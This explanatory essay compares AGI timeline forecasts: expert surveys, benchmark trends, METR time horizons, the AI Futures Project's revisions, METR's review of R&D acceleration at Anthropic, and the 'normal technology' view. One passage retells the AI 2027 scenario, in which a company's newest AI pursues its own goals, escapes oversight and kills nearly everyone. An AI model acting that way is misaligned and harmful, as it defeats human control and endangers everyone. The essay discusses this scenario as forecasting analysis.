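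Critics have objected to this kind of wording, mainly in the 2025 question about how many panellists will choose a slow, moderate or rapid scenario for 2030. As a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out, if a pollster expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning is not 55% and might be 90%. Similarly, a panellist who expects 30% of the panel to choose the slow scenario writes "30%", whether nearly certain of that figure or barely more confident than not.

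The AGI question doesn't have that defect, because panellists give the chance that a majority will agree.

### The MIT study of catastrophes by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an MIT study, surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and then revise their answers. The experts rated 24 kinds of harm but were not asked to predict when AGI will arrive. They judged that if things carry on as usual, 18 of the 24 each have a more than 10% chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030.

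An outcome counted as a catastrophe if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy or privacy. These thresholds differ greatly in severity. A single hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses, which is less than a thousandth of annual world output, while a million deaths from AI would be unprecedented. A 10% chance of any of these outcomes is therefore much less alarming than a 10% chance of a million deaths, and it is very different from the extinction risk that AI Impacts asked about.

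NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* lists some of the individual figures: 21.5% for dangerous capabilities in AI systems, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for the concentration of power, 16.6% for competition between developers and 12.8% for false information.

The experts' overall estimate of the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 could lie anywhere from 21.5% to 85% or more, and it's impossible to narrow that range without knowing how they thought about the overlap between the eighteen risks. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of escaping all of them would be 0.9 to the power of 18, or about 15%, which leaves an 85% chance of at least one. But the risks plainly aren't independent. An AI-designed virus that killed a million people would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a race between companies might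 have helped to cause it. If the risks overlapped completely, the total could be as low as the largest single figure, 21.5%.

In a later wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts and superforecasters thought a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050. If the yearly risk is constant, a 50% chance by 2050 implies about a 13% chance over five years. The MIT experts gave a higher probability than that to dangerous capabilities alone. The two groups defined harm differently, so this rough comparison doesn't prove either wrong, but the MIT figures look high.

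The MIT team also asked the experts to assume that governments and companies adopt pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, every probability fell, but none fell below 5% and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. It makes sense that unemployment and environmental harm remained high, because AI can contribute to both while working as intended. Testing a model won't reveal a fault when a company uses it to replace staff or runs a data centre on gas. The probability for false information no longer exceeded 10%, which suggests that the experts thought practical safeguards could do more about it.

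### Metaculus and Samotsvety

Some forecasters regularly update their answers, which survey respondents have little reason to do. The website Metaculus combines predictions from anyone who wants to make them. Its demanding definition of AGI requires a single system that can pass a long Turing test, do well on exams and programming problems, and assemble a model car. In October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, the median predicted date for such a system was 2040. By the end of 2024, it was about 2031.

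Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. In January 2023 they gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. A straight line between the first two figures gives even odds by about 2042 and a chance of about 39% by 2035. The expert panel gave roughly half that chance for 2039, even though it was polled more than three years later, after a great deal of progress. Part of the difference comes from the definition of AGI. Samotsvety's has to hold its own in conversation against a very able person who can consult experts, but it doesn't have to be on sale or cheap. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the choice of forecasters matters too.

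### How the forecasts have fared

The people who make forecasts for 2050 have also predicted nearer events, some of which we can already check. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared such predictions with what happened over 18 months. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Some readers accused him of believing company hype, but he now thinks he was too cautious.

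FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, illustrates the size of the error. In 2025, only 23% of the panel's experts expected AI to have nearly mastered it by the end of 2030. Todd, more optimistic than most, predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

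Forecasts about money and use were closer but mostly too low as well. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters thought people would be using AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

Even forecasts only a few months ahead quickly went out of date. In spring 2026, the median expert on the panel expected AI's time horizon, the length of software task it completes 80% of the time, to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a time horizon of 3.1 hours.

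Todd judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. The superforecasters' poor results make some sense, because they earned their reputation mostly by forecasting politics, where it usually works to predict little change from one year to the next.

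Todd's comparison probably makes the error look somewhat worse than it was. A prediction for 2030 that is too low can be proved wrong in 2026, as soon as AI passes the number, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until 2030, so underestimates show up first. The benchmarks also aren't independent evidence, because the same few models are tested on all of them and one unexpectedly good year raises every score. And Todd was scoring his own predictions along with everyone else's, though he was hard on himself. But the prediction about work tasks was for a date that has passed, and it was also too low. It would take a strong selection effect to produce errors as large as those on FrontierMath.

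Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't had one.

### From benchmarks to AGI

Forecasts for AGI can't be corrected by subtracting the number of years people were off on the benchmarks, as the AI Impacts survey shows. In December 2024 the researchers' median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026, 28 years early. Subtracting 28 years from their 2042 date for machines doing every task better than people gives 2014, a decade before they made the forecast.

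The researchers were wrong about the order of AI advances as well as their speed. They expected a machine that could do all ordinary human work to come before a great mathematical proof by AI, but the proof came first. The fact that AI in 2026 is far better at mathematics than expected is therefore weaker evidence of how well it can run a school or settle a strike.

The expert panel's definition makes this worse because it requires success in every desk occupation. The date depends on the job that is hardest for AI, and an average score on a mathematics test is weak evidence of how well AI can do that job. FrontierMath problems are also easy to mark because they have known answers. Much professional work has no answer key, and a client may not find out for years whether the advice was good.

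The misses are still evidence. Say a forecaster begins with a 15% chance of AGI by 2035. She gives a weight of 10% to a "fast" view of AI, on which the chance would be 60%, and 90% to a "slow" view, on which it would be 10%. Now the benchmark scores soar. She thinks this had an 80% chance of happening on the fast view and only 20% on the slow one. The weight on the fast view rises to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31,

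and her probability of AGI by 2035 becomes 0.31 × 0.6 + 0.69 × 0.1, or about 25%. That is a big change, but nothing like the jump in the scores. If she had thought that mathematics scores would probably soar on either view, she would hardly have moved at all. Much of the dispute over what the benchmarks mean comes down to those two percentages, the 80 and the 20.

The real panel's views have changed less than hers did. The institute repeated a question about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of past technologies, on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The later answers came in the spring of 2026, before OpenAI published its solution to the Millennium Prize problem.

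The Cybernews poll of 103 researchers followed in the first nine days of October. Besides the 22.3% who said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, Playtech reports. Together, about two thirds thought that AGI already existed or would arrive by 2031. The sample was small and the definition loose, so this result can't fairly be compared with 2042 or 2058. The researchers were less confident about the methods than about the date, with 52.4% saying that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% must therefore believe both that it needs one and that it will arrive by 2031, if it hasn't already.

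## The AI 2027 scenario and its revisions

Most of the people polled expect AGI in the 2040s or later. The AI Futures Project, a small group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects it within a few years, mainly because its members think AI will take over the work of improving AI. The group presented this forecast as a story, "AI 2027", in April 2025 and turned it into a numerical model that December. It has changed its dates several times since.

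### The story

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. In early 2026 its programmers hand much of their coding to the company's own AI, and its algorithms improve about 50% faster than they otherwise would. By March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that codes as well as the best programmers and far faster, and it runs 200,000 copies. But algorithms improve at only about four times the normal speed, because computing power is limited and people still decide which experiments to run. By September a newer system makes those decisions better than people do. Progress is then about fifty times as fast as normal, and superintelligence arrives around the end of the year.

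Coding comes first because a computer can check whether a program passes its tests, so developers can train an AI on millions of attempts without a person marking each one. A computer can't check a choice of research project this way. But once code is quick to write, researchers can try more ideas, which leads to better AI, and eventually the AI is good enough to choose the ideas as well. From then on, each AI builds a better one, a process called recursive self-improvement.

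The disaster in the story is unintended. In September 2027, OpenBrain's staff find evidence that their newest system is pursuing its own goals, while a Chinese rival is only months behind. In one ending, the company presses on, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and goes back to systems it can oversee, which leaves a handful of people with enormous power. OpenBrain's managers in the first ending want to stay ahead so badly that they discount the warning, an example of what Merton called the imperious immediacy of interest.

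The title misled many readers about the forecast. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median estimates were later, and Kokotajlo's was 2028.

### Time horizons

For a year, the group's main evidence about coding was the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR usually reports the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert, not the AI.

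No single test was easy enough for the models of 2019 and hard enough for those of 2025, so METR combined three sets of tasks. As *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains, one set has 66 small steps of software work that take a person between one and thirty seconds. Another, RE-Bench, has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR puts all the tasks on one scale by how long they take people to complete. It runs each AI on the tasks and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model that succeeds at 90% of ten-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and hardly any two-day tasks has a 50% time horizon of two hours.

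METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. Since then it has grown faster. The newsletter Understanding AI puts the horizon at four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or about seven and a half doublings at an average of less than five months each.

Suppose an AI could replace a company's programmers once its horizon reached a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon would have to grow 167-fold, which takes 7.4 doublings. That would take 52 months, until mid-2030, if the horizon doubled every seven months, or 30 months, until the summer of 2028, if it doubled every four.

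But an employer would want an AI that succeeds more than half the time. At an 80% success rate, the longest horizon METR had measured by the spring of 2026 was 3.1 hours, which is 9.3 doublings short of a year. At four months per doubling, the horizon would reach a year in mid-2029. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it would get there in about 25 months, in mid-2028. We can't yet tell from the data which trend is right, because the two look almost the same over a few doublings.

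In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge this weakness and a worse one, which is that nobody knows what horizon an AI needs before it can replace programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The measurements are also becoming less reliable. In the discussion under *METR Time Horizons*, one reader suspected that noise had inflated the latest 50% figures, and another replied that some of METR's own staff thought so too. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. The difficulty grows with the length of the tasks, because setting a month-long task requires paying an expert to spend a month on it.

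### The model's three stages

The AI Futures Model, which the group published in December 2025, expresses the scenario's chain of events as equations. Its main quantity is effective computation, the adjusted measure that Cotra underestimated.

In the opening stage, AI automates coding. More chips and better algorithms raise effective computation, which makes AI better at coding, and better coding speeds up the search for better algorithms. The stage ends with what the group calls an Automated Coder. At that point the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

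AI then has to acquire what the group calls research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Human researchers still supply most of this taste when the stage begins, and they limit the value of fast coding. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

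After that AI does all the research, and the model's last stage covers how fast it goes on to AGI, in the sense of beating top experts at virtually everything, and then to superintelligence. Full automation doesn't guarantee an explosion. Say it takes six months to make the software twice as efficient, and the improved AI does research 1.5 times as fast. The easy ideas are gone, so the next doubling takes 1.2 times as much research. It lasts

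6 × 1.2 / 1.5 = 4.8 months.

The next doubling lasts 3.8 months, and on paper an infinite number of doublings would fit into two and a half years, though chips and electricity would run out long before that. If each doubling instead takes 1.8 times as much research as the last, the second lasts 7.2 months and the third 8.6, so progress slows even though AI keeps building better AI. Economists have found that ideas get harder to find in many fields, but nobody has measured these two numbers for a laboratory without people.

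### Three revisions before November 2026

The new model moved the dates later. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder became late 2029 and Eli Lifland's early 2032, with superintelligence at around 2034. Some newspapers reported 2034 as the group's new date for AGI, but AGI comes earlier in the model. The dates moved mainly because the group now expected less help from AI in the years before it could automate coding completely, a judgement the group changed less than a year later.

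| Published | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April 2026 the forecast dates moved about a year and a half earlier. METR had improved its test and added new models, and the time horizon was growing faster than the forecasters had assumed. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the 80% horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one. This second change, which is a matter of judgement, removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. The shorter doubling time has a larger effect, saving roughly 14 months over nine or ten doublings.

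Evidence from outside the tests supported the same conclusion. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release.

The August revision changed the dates less but the method more. Lifland and colleagues wanted a measure that didn't depend on guessing the right time horizon, and chose "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they treat AI's contribution as the uplift minus 1 and assume it grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a contribution that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The contribution must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. He and his colleagues expect growth to be somewhat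 faster than exponential, which would make the date earlier.

The uplift in August 2026 is the least reliable of these numbers. In April, Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at about 4 on average. Experiments give much lower figures. METR found in early 2025 that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI. In a similar experiment later, METR (2026) estimated that programmers from the original group took 18% less time with AI, an uplift of about 1.2, while new recruits took only 4% less. Both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thinks the true effect could be much larger, because the programmers who gained most from AI were the least willing to do experimental tasks without it.

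Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that, on standard economic assumptions, this more than doubles a researcher's output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That is a big assumption, because AI often writes more lines than necessary. Kwa is a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, and some colleagues disagree with it.

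This dispute shifts the estimated date by only a year. With an uplift of 1.2 instead of 2, AI's contribution needs 6.6 doublings to reach 19, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2029. Estimates based on time horizons, uplift and AI companies' revenue all gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The group also compared events with *AI 2027* and judged that real progress was 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

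### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company behind Claude. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff surveys and about fifteen interviews. METR relied on this material and didn't try the unreleased models itself.

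METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score to compare models of different generations. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about two years' progress, at the old rate, in one. Much of the evidence for a lasting change comes from models the public hasn't seen. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October.

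METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October, while other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Brinsa (2026) highlights two of the interviews in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

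In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this estimate little weight. Even if it were accurate, research might not speed up by as much, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the result. People also still directed the work. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although staff reported "signs of life".

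The public can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. METR wrote that readers now had to rely on its judgement more than they ideally should.

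There are reasons to trust that judgement. METR takes no payment for such work, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed the offer and had a colleague review that person's work.

METR also contradicted its host, Anthropic, which had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic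 had understated its progress shortly before selling shares to the public, although people often suspect AI companies of exaggerating their progress to impress investors.

### From a doubled pace to 2027

Five days later Lifland's group published new forecasts, and METR's assessment was the biggest single reason for the change. The group needed to know how much faster AI alone was making progress, and put it at 1.7 times the historical pace. Simple arithmetic on METR's figures gives the same answer. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and if AI caused 80% of that, its effect is

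1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

Both inputs are uncertain, and the result varies widely across the range METR considers plausible. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, the effect is much smaller.

| Overall pace compared with before | AI's effect if it caused 80% | AI's effect if it caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.9 times | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3 times | 2.60 | 2.00 |

A 1.7-fold speedup in overall progress is more impressive than a 1.7-fold gain in staff productivity, because research also needs computing power, which AI doesn't multiply in the same way. If progress with a fixed stock of chips grows only as the square root of researchers' work, AI would have to multiply that work by 1.7 squared, or about 2.9, to speed up progress by a factor of 1.7.

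Almost nobody had expected this. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The group estimated that events had moved from behind the *AI 2027* timeline to five months ahead of it.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive.

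| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Keep only those runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing amount of research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
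| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, in which software alone feeds an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |

They all concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they based their 35–65% chance of AGI before 2028 on this. Lifland agreed even though in August his median for the Automated Coder, an earlier milestone, had been 2030.

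The six methods largely share the same evidence, from one company over about a year, so the fact that they mostly agree on a single year is less convincing than it sounds. If Anthropic's index exaggerates the acceleration, several of the dates are too early for the same reason. The latest date comes from the one method that relies mainly on what staff say about their own productivity, which METR thought was the weakest evidence.

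The February date comes from the most elaborate method and probably deserves the least trust. The AI Futures Model produces thousands of possible histories, and the group discarded every one that didn't match the estimated speed-up of 1.7. Hardly any matched, and those that did were the fastest the model could produce. If the model was sound, the rarity of these histories suggests that the noisy 1.7 estimate was probably too high, and the group should have moved only part of the way towards it. If the model was wrong, there is little reason to trust what the remaining histories imply about the following year. The group looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. When it also required the histories to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later.

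The straight-line methods are easier to defend because they require only another year of progress like the last one, without an intelligence explosion. Most of them still give a date of 2027.

### Where the inference could fail

The capabilities index mostly measures tasks with answers that are easy to check, but a Superhuman AI Researcher needs research taste, which is about as hard to check as any skill in the field. An AI can get twice as good at writing a program to a specification while getting only slightly better at deciding which program is worth writing. METR says it doesn't know how far the acceleration extends to broader and less well-defined work. It also notes that the index has sometimes understated how fast AI's practical effects were growing, so the index could either overstate or understate progress.

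Anthropic's earlier rate of progress may have been unusually low, which would make an ordinary year look like an acceleration. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR included models from all developers, the acceleration factor fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's older scores are too low or because its models are less closely tuned to tests than its rivals'. If AI still caused 80% of the acceleration, AI's effect would be about 1.3, roughly what Greenblatt had expected, instead of 1.7.

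Progress across the field was already relatively fast during the period METR used for comparison. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index had been rising almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and it happened without much help from AI systems doing research. A new training method could likewise have sped up Anthropic's progress in late 2025, when METR thinks causes other than such help mattered most.

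As Brinsa explains, the 95% interval reflects only uncertainty about each model's score, so it doesn't cover any of this. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would leave hardly anything to explain, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

A sudden jump could also look like a trend. *Over eight months of progress in two*, written after the release of Claude Mythos Preview, asked whether the leap in that model's scores was a temporary boost or the start of faster progress. For several months the public data fitted both explanations. A temporary boost is now less likely because the unreleased models' scores continue the steeper trend. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same point in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, arguing that a single step up could explain the released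 models' scores, but not once the unreleased models are included.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, hardly changed his views after METR's assessment because he had already expected something like it. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong, progress could hit a bottleneck, or companies could choose to stop.

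Bottlenecks are the hardest of these to judge from outside. METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more and isn't confident in the result. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis. The most likely bottleneck is computing power for experiments, an objection a reader also raised with Cotra in 2022. If AI proposes ten times as many experiments and the company can run only twice as many, most of the proposals wait, and good taste in choosing experiments matters more than speed. Past acceleration doesn't rule this out, since a bottleneck often has no effect until the work that feeds into it speeds up.

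These doubts are good reasons to put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 lower than the group does, but much weaker reasons to go back to expecting AGI in the 2040s. Suppose that AI's true effect is 1.3 and that the next steps take three times as long as the group expects. The group expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027, about a year after the forecast. It would instead arrive around the start of 2030, leaving almost six years for AGI to follow by the end of 2035. Someone who expects AGI after 2035 has to believe that something will stop the process or slow it drastically, and research taste is the most plausible candidate.

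People might also slow AI progress on purpose, which the group's numbers don't account for. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. METR's staff were still working at Anthropic at the time. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its goal of building an AI researcher by March 2028.

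## The case that AI will change society slowly

AGI could arrive in 2027 and still leave most people's working lives much the same in 2035. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known case for expecting something like this. They argued that AI's effects on the economy and society will take decades, however fast the technology improves. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will spread the way earlier tools did. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean minor. They offered their forecast as the median outcome and gave no probabilities.

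### From invention to use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four parts of AI progress that people often treat as one. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, that make AI more capable. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is one person's or one firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new job descriptions, laws and habits. AI companies largely set the pace of invention, but they have much less control over the other three.

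Products take a long time to develop where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero needed only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human, because losing a game harms nobody. Self-driving cars improve in a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in harder conditions and so collect better data, but this has taken more than two decades because nobody could responsibly fill the roads with half-trained cars. People in organisations also know a great deal that they have never written down. An AI has to learn this on the job, perhaps separately in each company, and privacy rules may stop companies from pooling what it learns.

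Hospitals have good reason to be cautious. Epic, which makes hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests. In real hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors far too many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software to predict what will happen to individual people, in fields such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

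Even where mistakes do little harm, people change their habits slowly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Personal computers had reached 20% of adults after three years, but they cost far more than a chatbot and their owners may have used them more heavily. AI use has grown since then, reaching 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, although shares of tasks and hours aren't directly comparable.

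Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. The economic historian Paul David found that its productivity benefits barely showed in the statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Steam-powered factories ran all their machines from one central shaft, and replacing the steam engine with a big electric motor saved little. To gain more, as the newsletter Roots of Progress explains, owners had to give each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order the work flowed. That meant redesigning the building, retraining the workers and managing them differently, and owners could only learn how by trying.

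### Why AGI might pass without a jolt

Narayanan and Kapoor applied this argument to AGI in *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay they wrote after OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025. They expect AGI to be hard to recognise and to have no immediate impact. Some prominent commentators thought o3 was already a kind of AGI, while others saw only a marginal improvement. The essay contrasts this with the atomic bomb, whose success nobody could doubt and which changed world politics almost at once.

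They also object to the usual definitions of AGI. They think OpenAI's definition, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, describes the world rather than a machine. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, which they think people won't and shouldn't do. This is a fair complaint about OpenAI's wording, but it has less force against the expert panel's definition, which compares machines with professionals task by task.

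The work that AI would have to do to replace people may also change. When machines take over a task, its price falls, and people shift to work that machines can't yet do, some of which doesn't exist today. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI on freelance work, offers a good reply. The electronic calculator replaced the people who did sums for a living, but it couldn't do the jobs they moved to. An AI with enough general skill to do all of today's remote work could probably do the new jobs too.

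Falling prices are also a reason to doubt that AGI would bring explosive growth. Suppose people spend 30% of their money on things that AI helps to make, where productivity grows by 20% a year. They spend the other 70% on things such as care and building work, where it grows by 1%. Overall productivity then grows by

0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 1 = 6.7% a year.

But as the AI-made things get cheaper, they may take up a smaller share of spending. Once that share is down to 10%, growth is

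0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9%,

which is nowhere near the 20–30% in Cotra's definition of transformative AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point in words, saying that the weakest sector will hold back long-term growth. They add that annual growth in the Industrial Revolution averaged under 3% and that the internet hardly affected output at all. The sum comes out very differently if AI also learns to do the care and building work, but that would take capable robots as well as clever software.

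### What the 2026 version concedes

On 10 November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan launched a research organisation, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) place themselves between two groups. Many heads of AI companies take the technology's potential seriously but ignore whatever might slow its effects. Others understand these obstacles well but treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and want the technology to fit around them.

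Kapoor and colleagues give an example from medicine, in which an enthusiast says that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases and a sceptic replies that clinical trials take years whatever AI discovers. They think the sceptic is right about the obstacle but should also ask how to make trials faster.

This is partly a concession. They now call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and say that adapting to it will require "dramatic institutional change". But their position has changed less than this suggests, because the 2025 essay had already compared AI to electricity and accepted that its capabilities would probably increase indefinitely.

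They have changed their views more on recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they thought AI research would probably become more automated gradually, without a decisive moment, and that the pace of invention mattered little to society anyway, though they acknowledged they might be wrong. Measuring progress towards self-improvement is now first on their list of research plans.

They still hold the central claim that people and organisations will limit the pace of social change more than AI's capabilities will. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September fits this pattern, because a computer can check a proof. But the research experiment is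 from July or earlier, before the current models came out, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it regularly.

Slow diffusion is less reassuring about deliberate harm. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026 that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. New kinds of cyberattack could therefore arrive within months, even if new medicines take decades to reach patients.

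### The Remote Labor Index

Narayanan and Kapoor have long complained that AI benchmarks measure the wrong things. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but lawyers spend little time answering exam questions. The Remote Labor Index is an attempt to test AI on work that somebody paid for.

Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 finished projects, mostly by buying them from freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects include architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project took its freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took more than 100 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and produces its own version. Three evaluators compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the AI does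 at least as well as the human.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. Some agents submitted corrupt or empty files. One video lasted eight seconds instead of the requested eight minutes, and in another project a house's appearance changed from one view to the next. Manus's successes were mostly small jobs, so it would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%.

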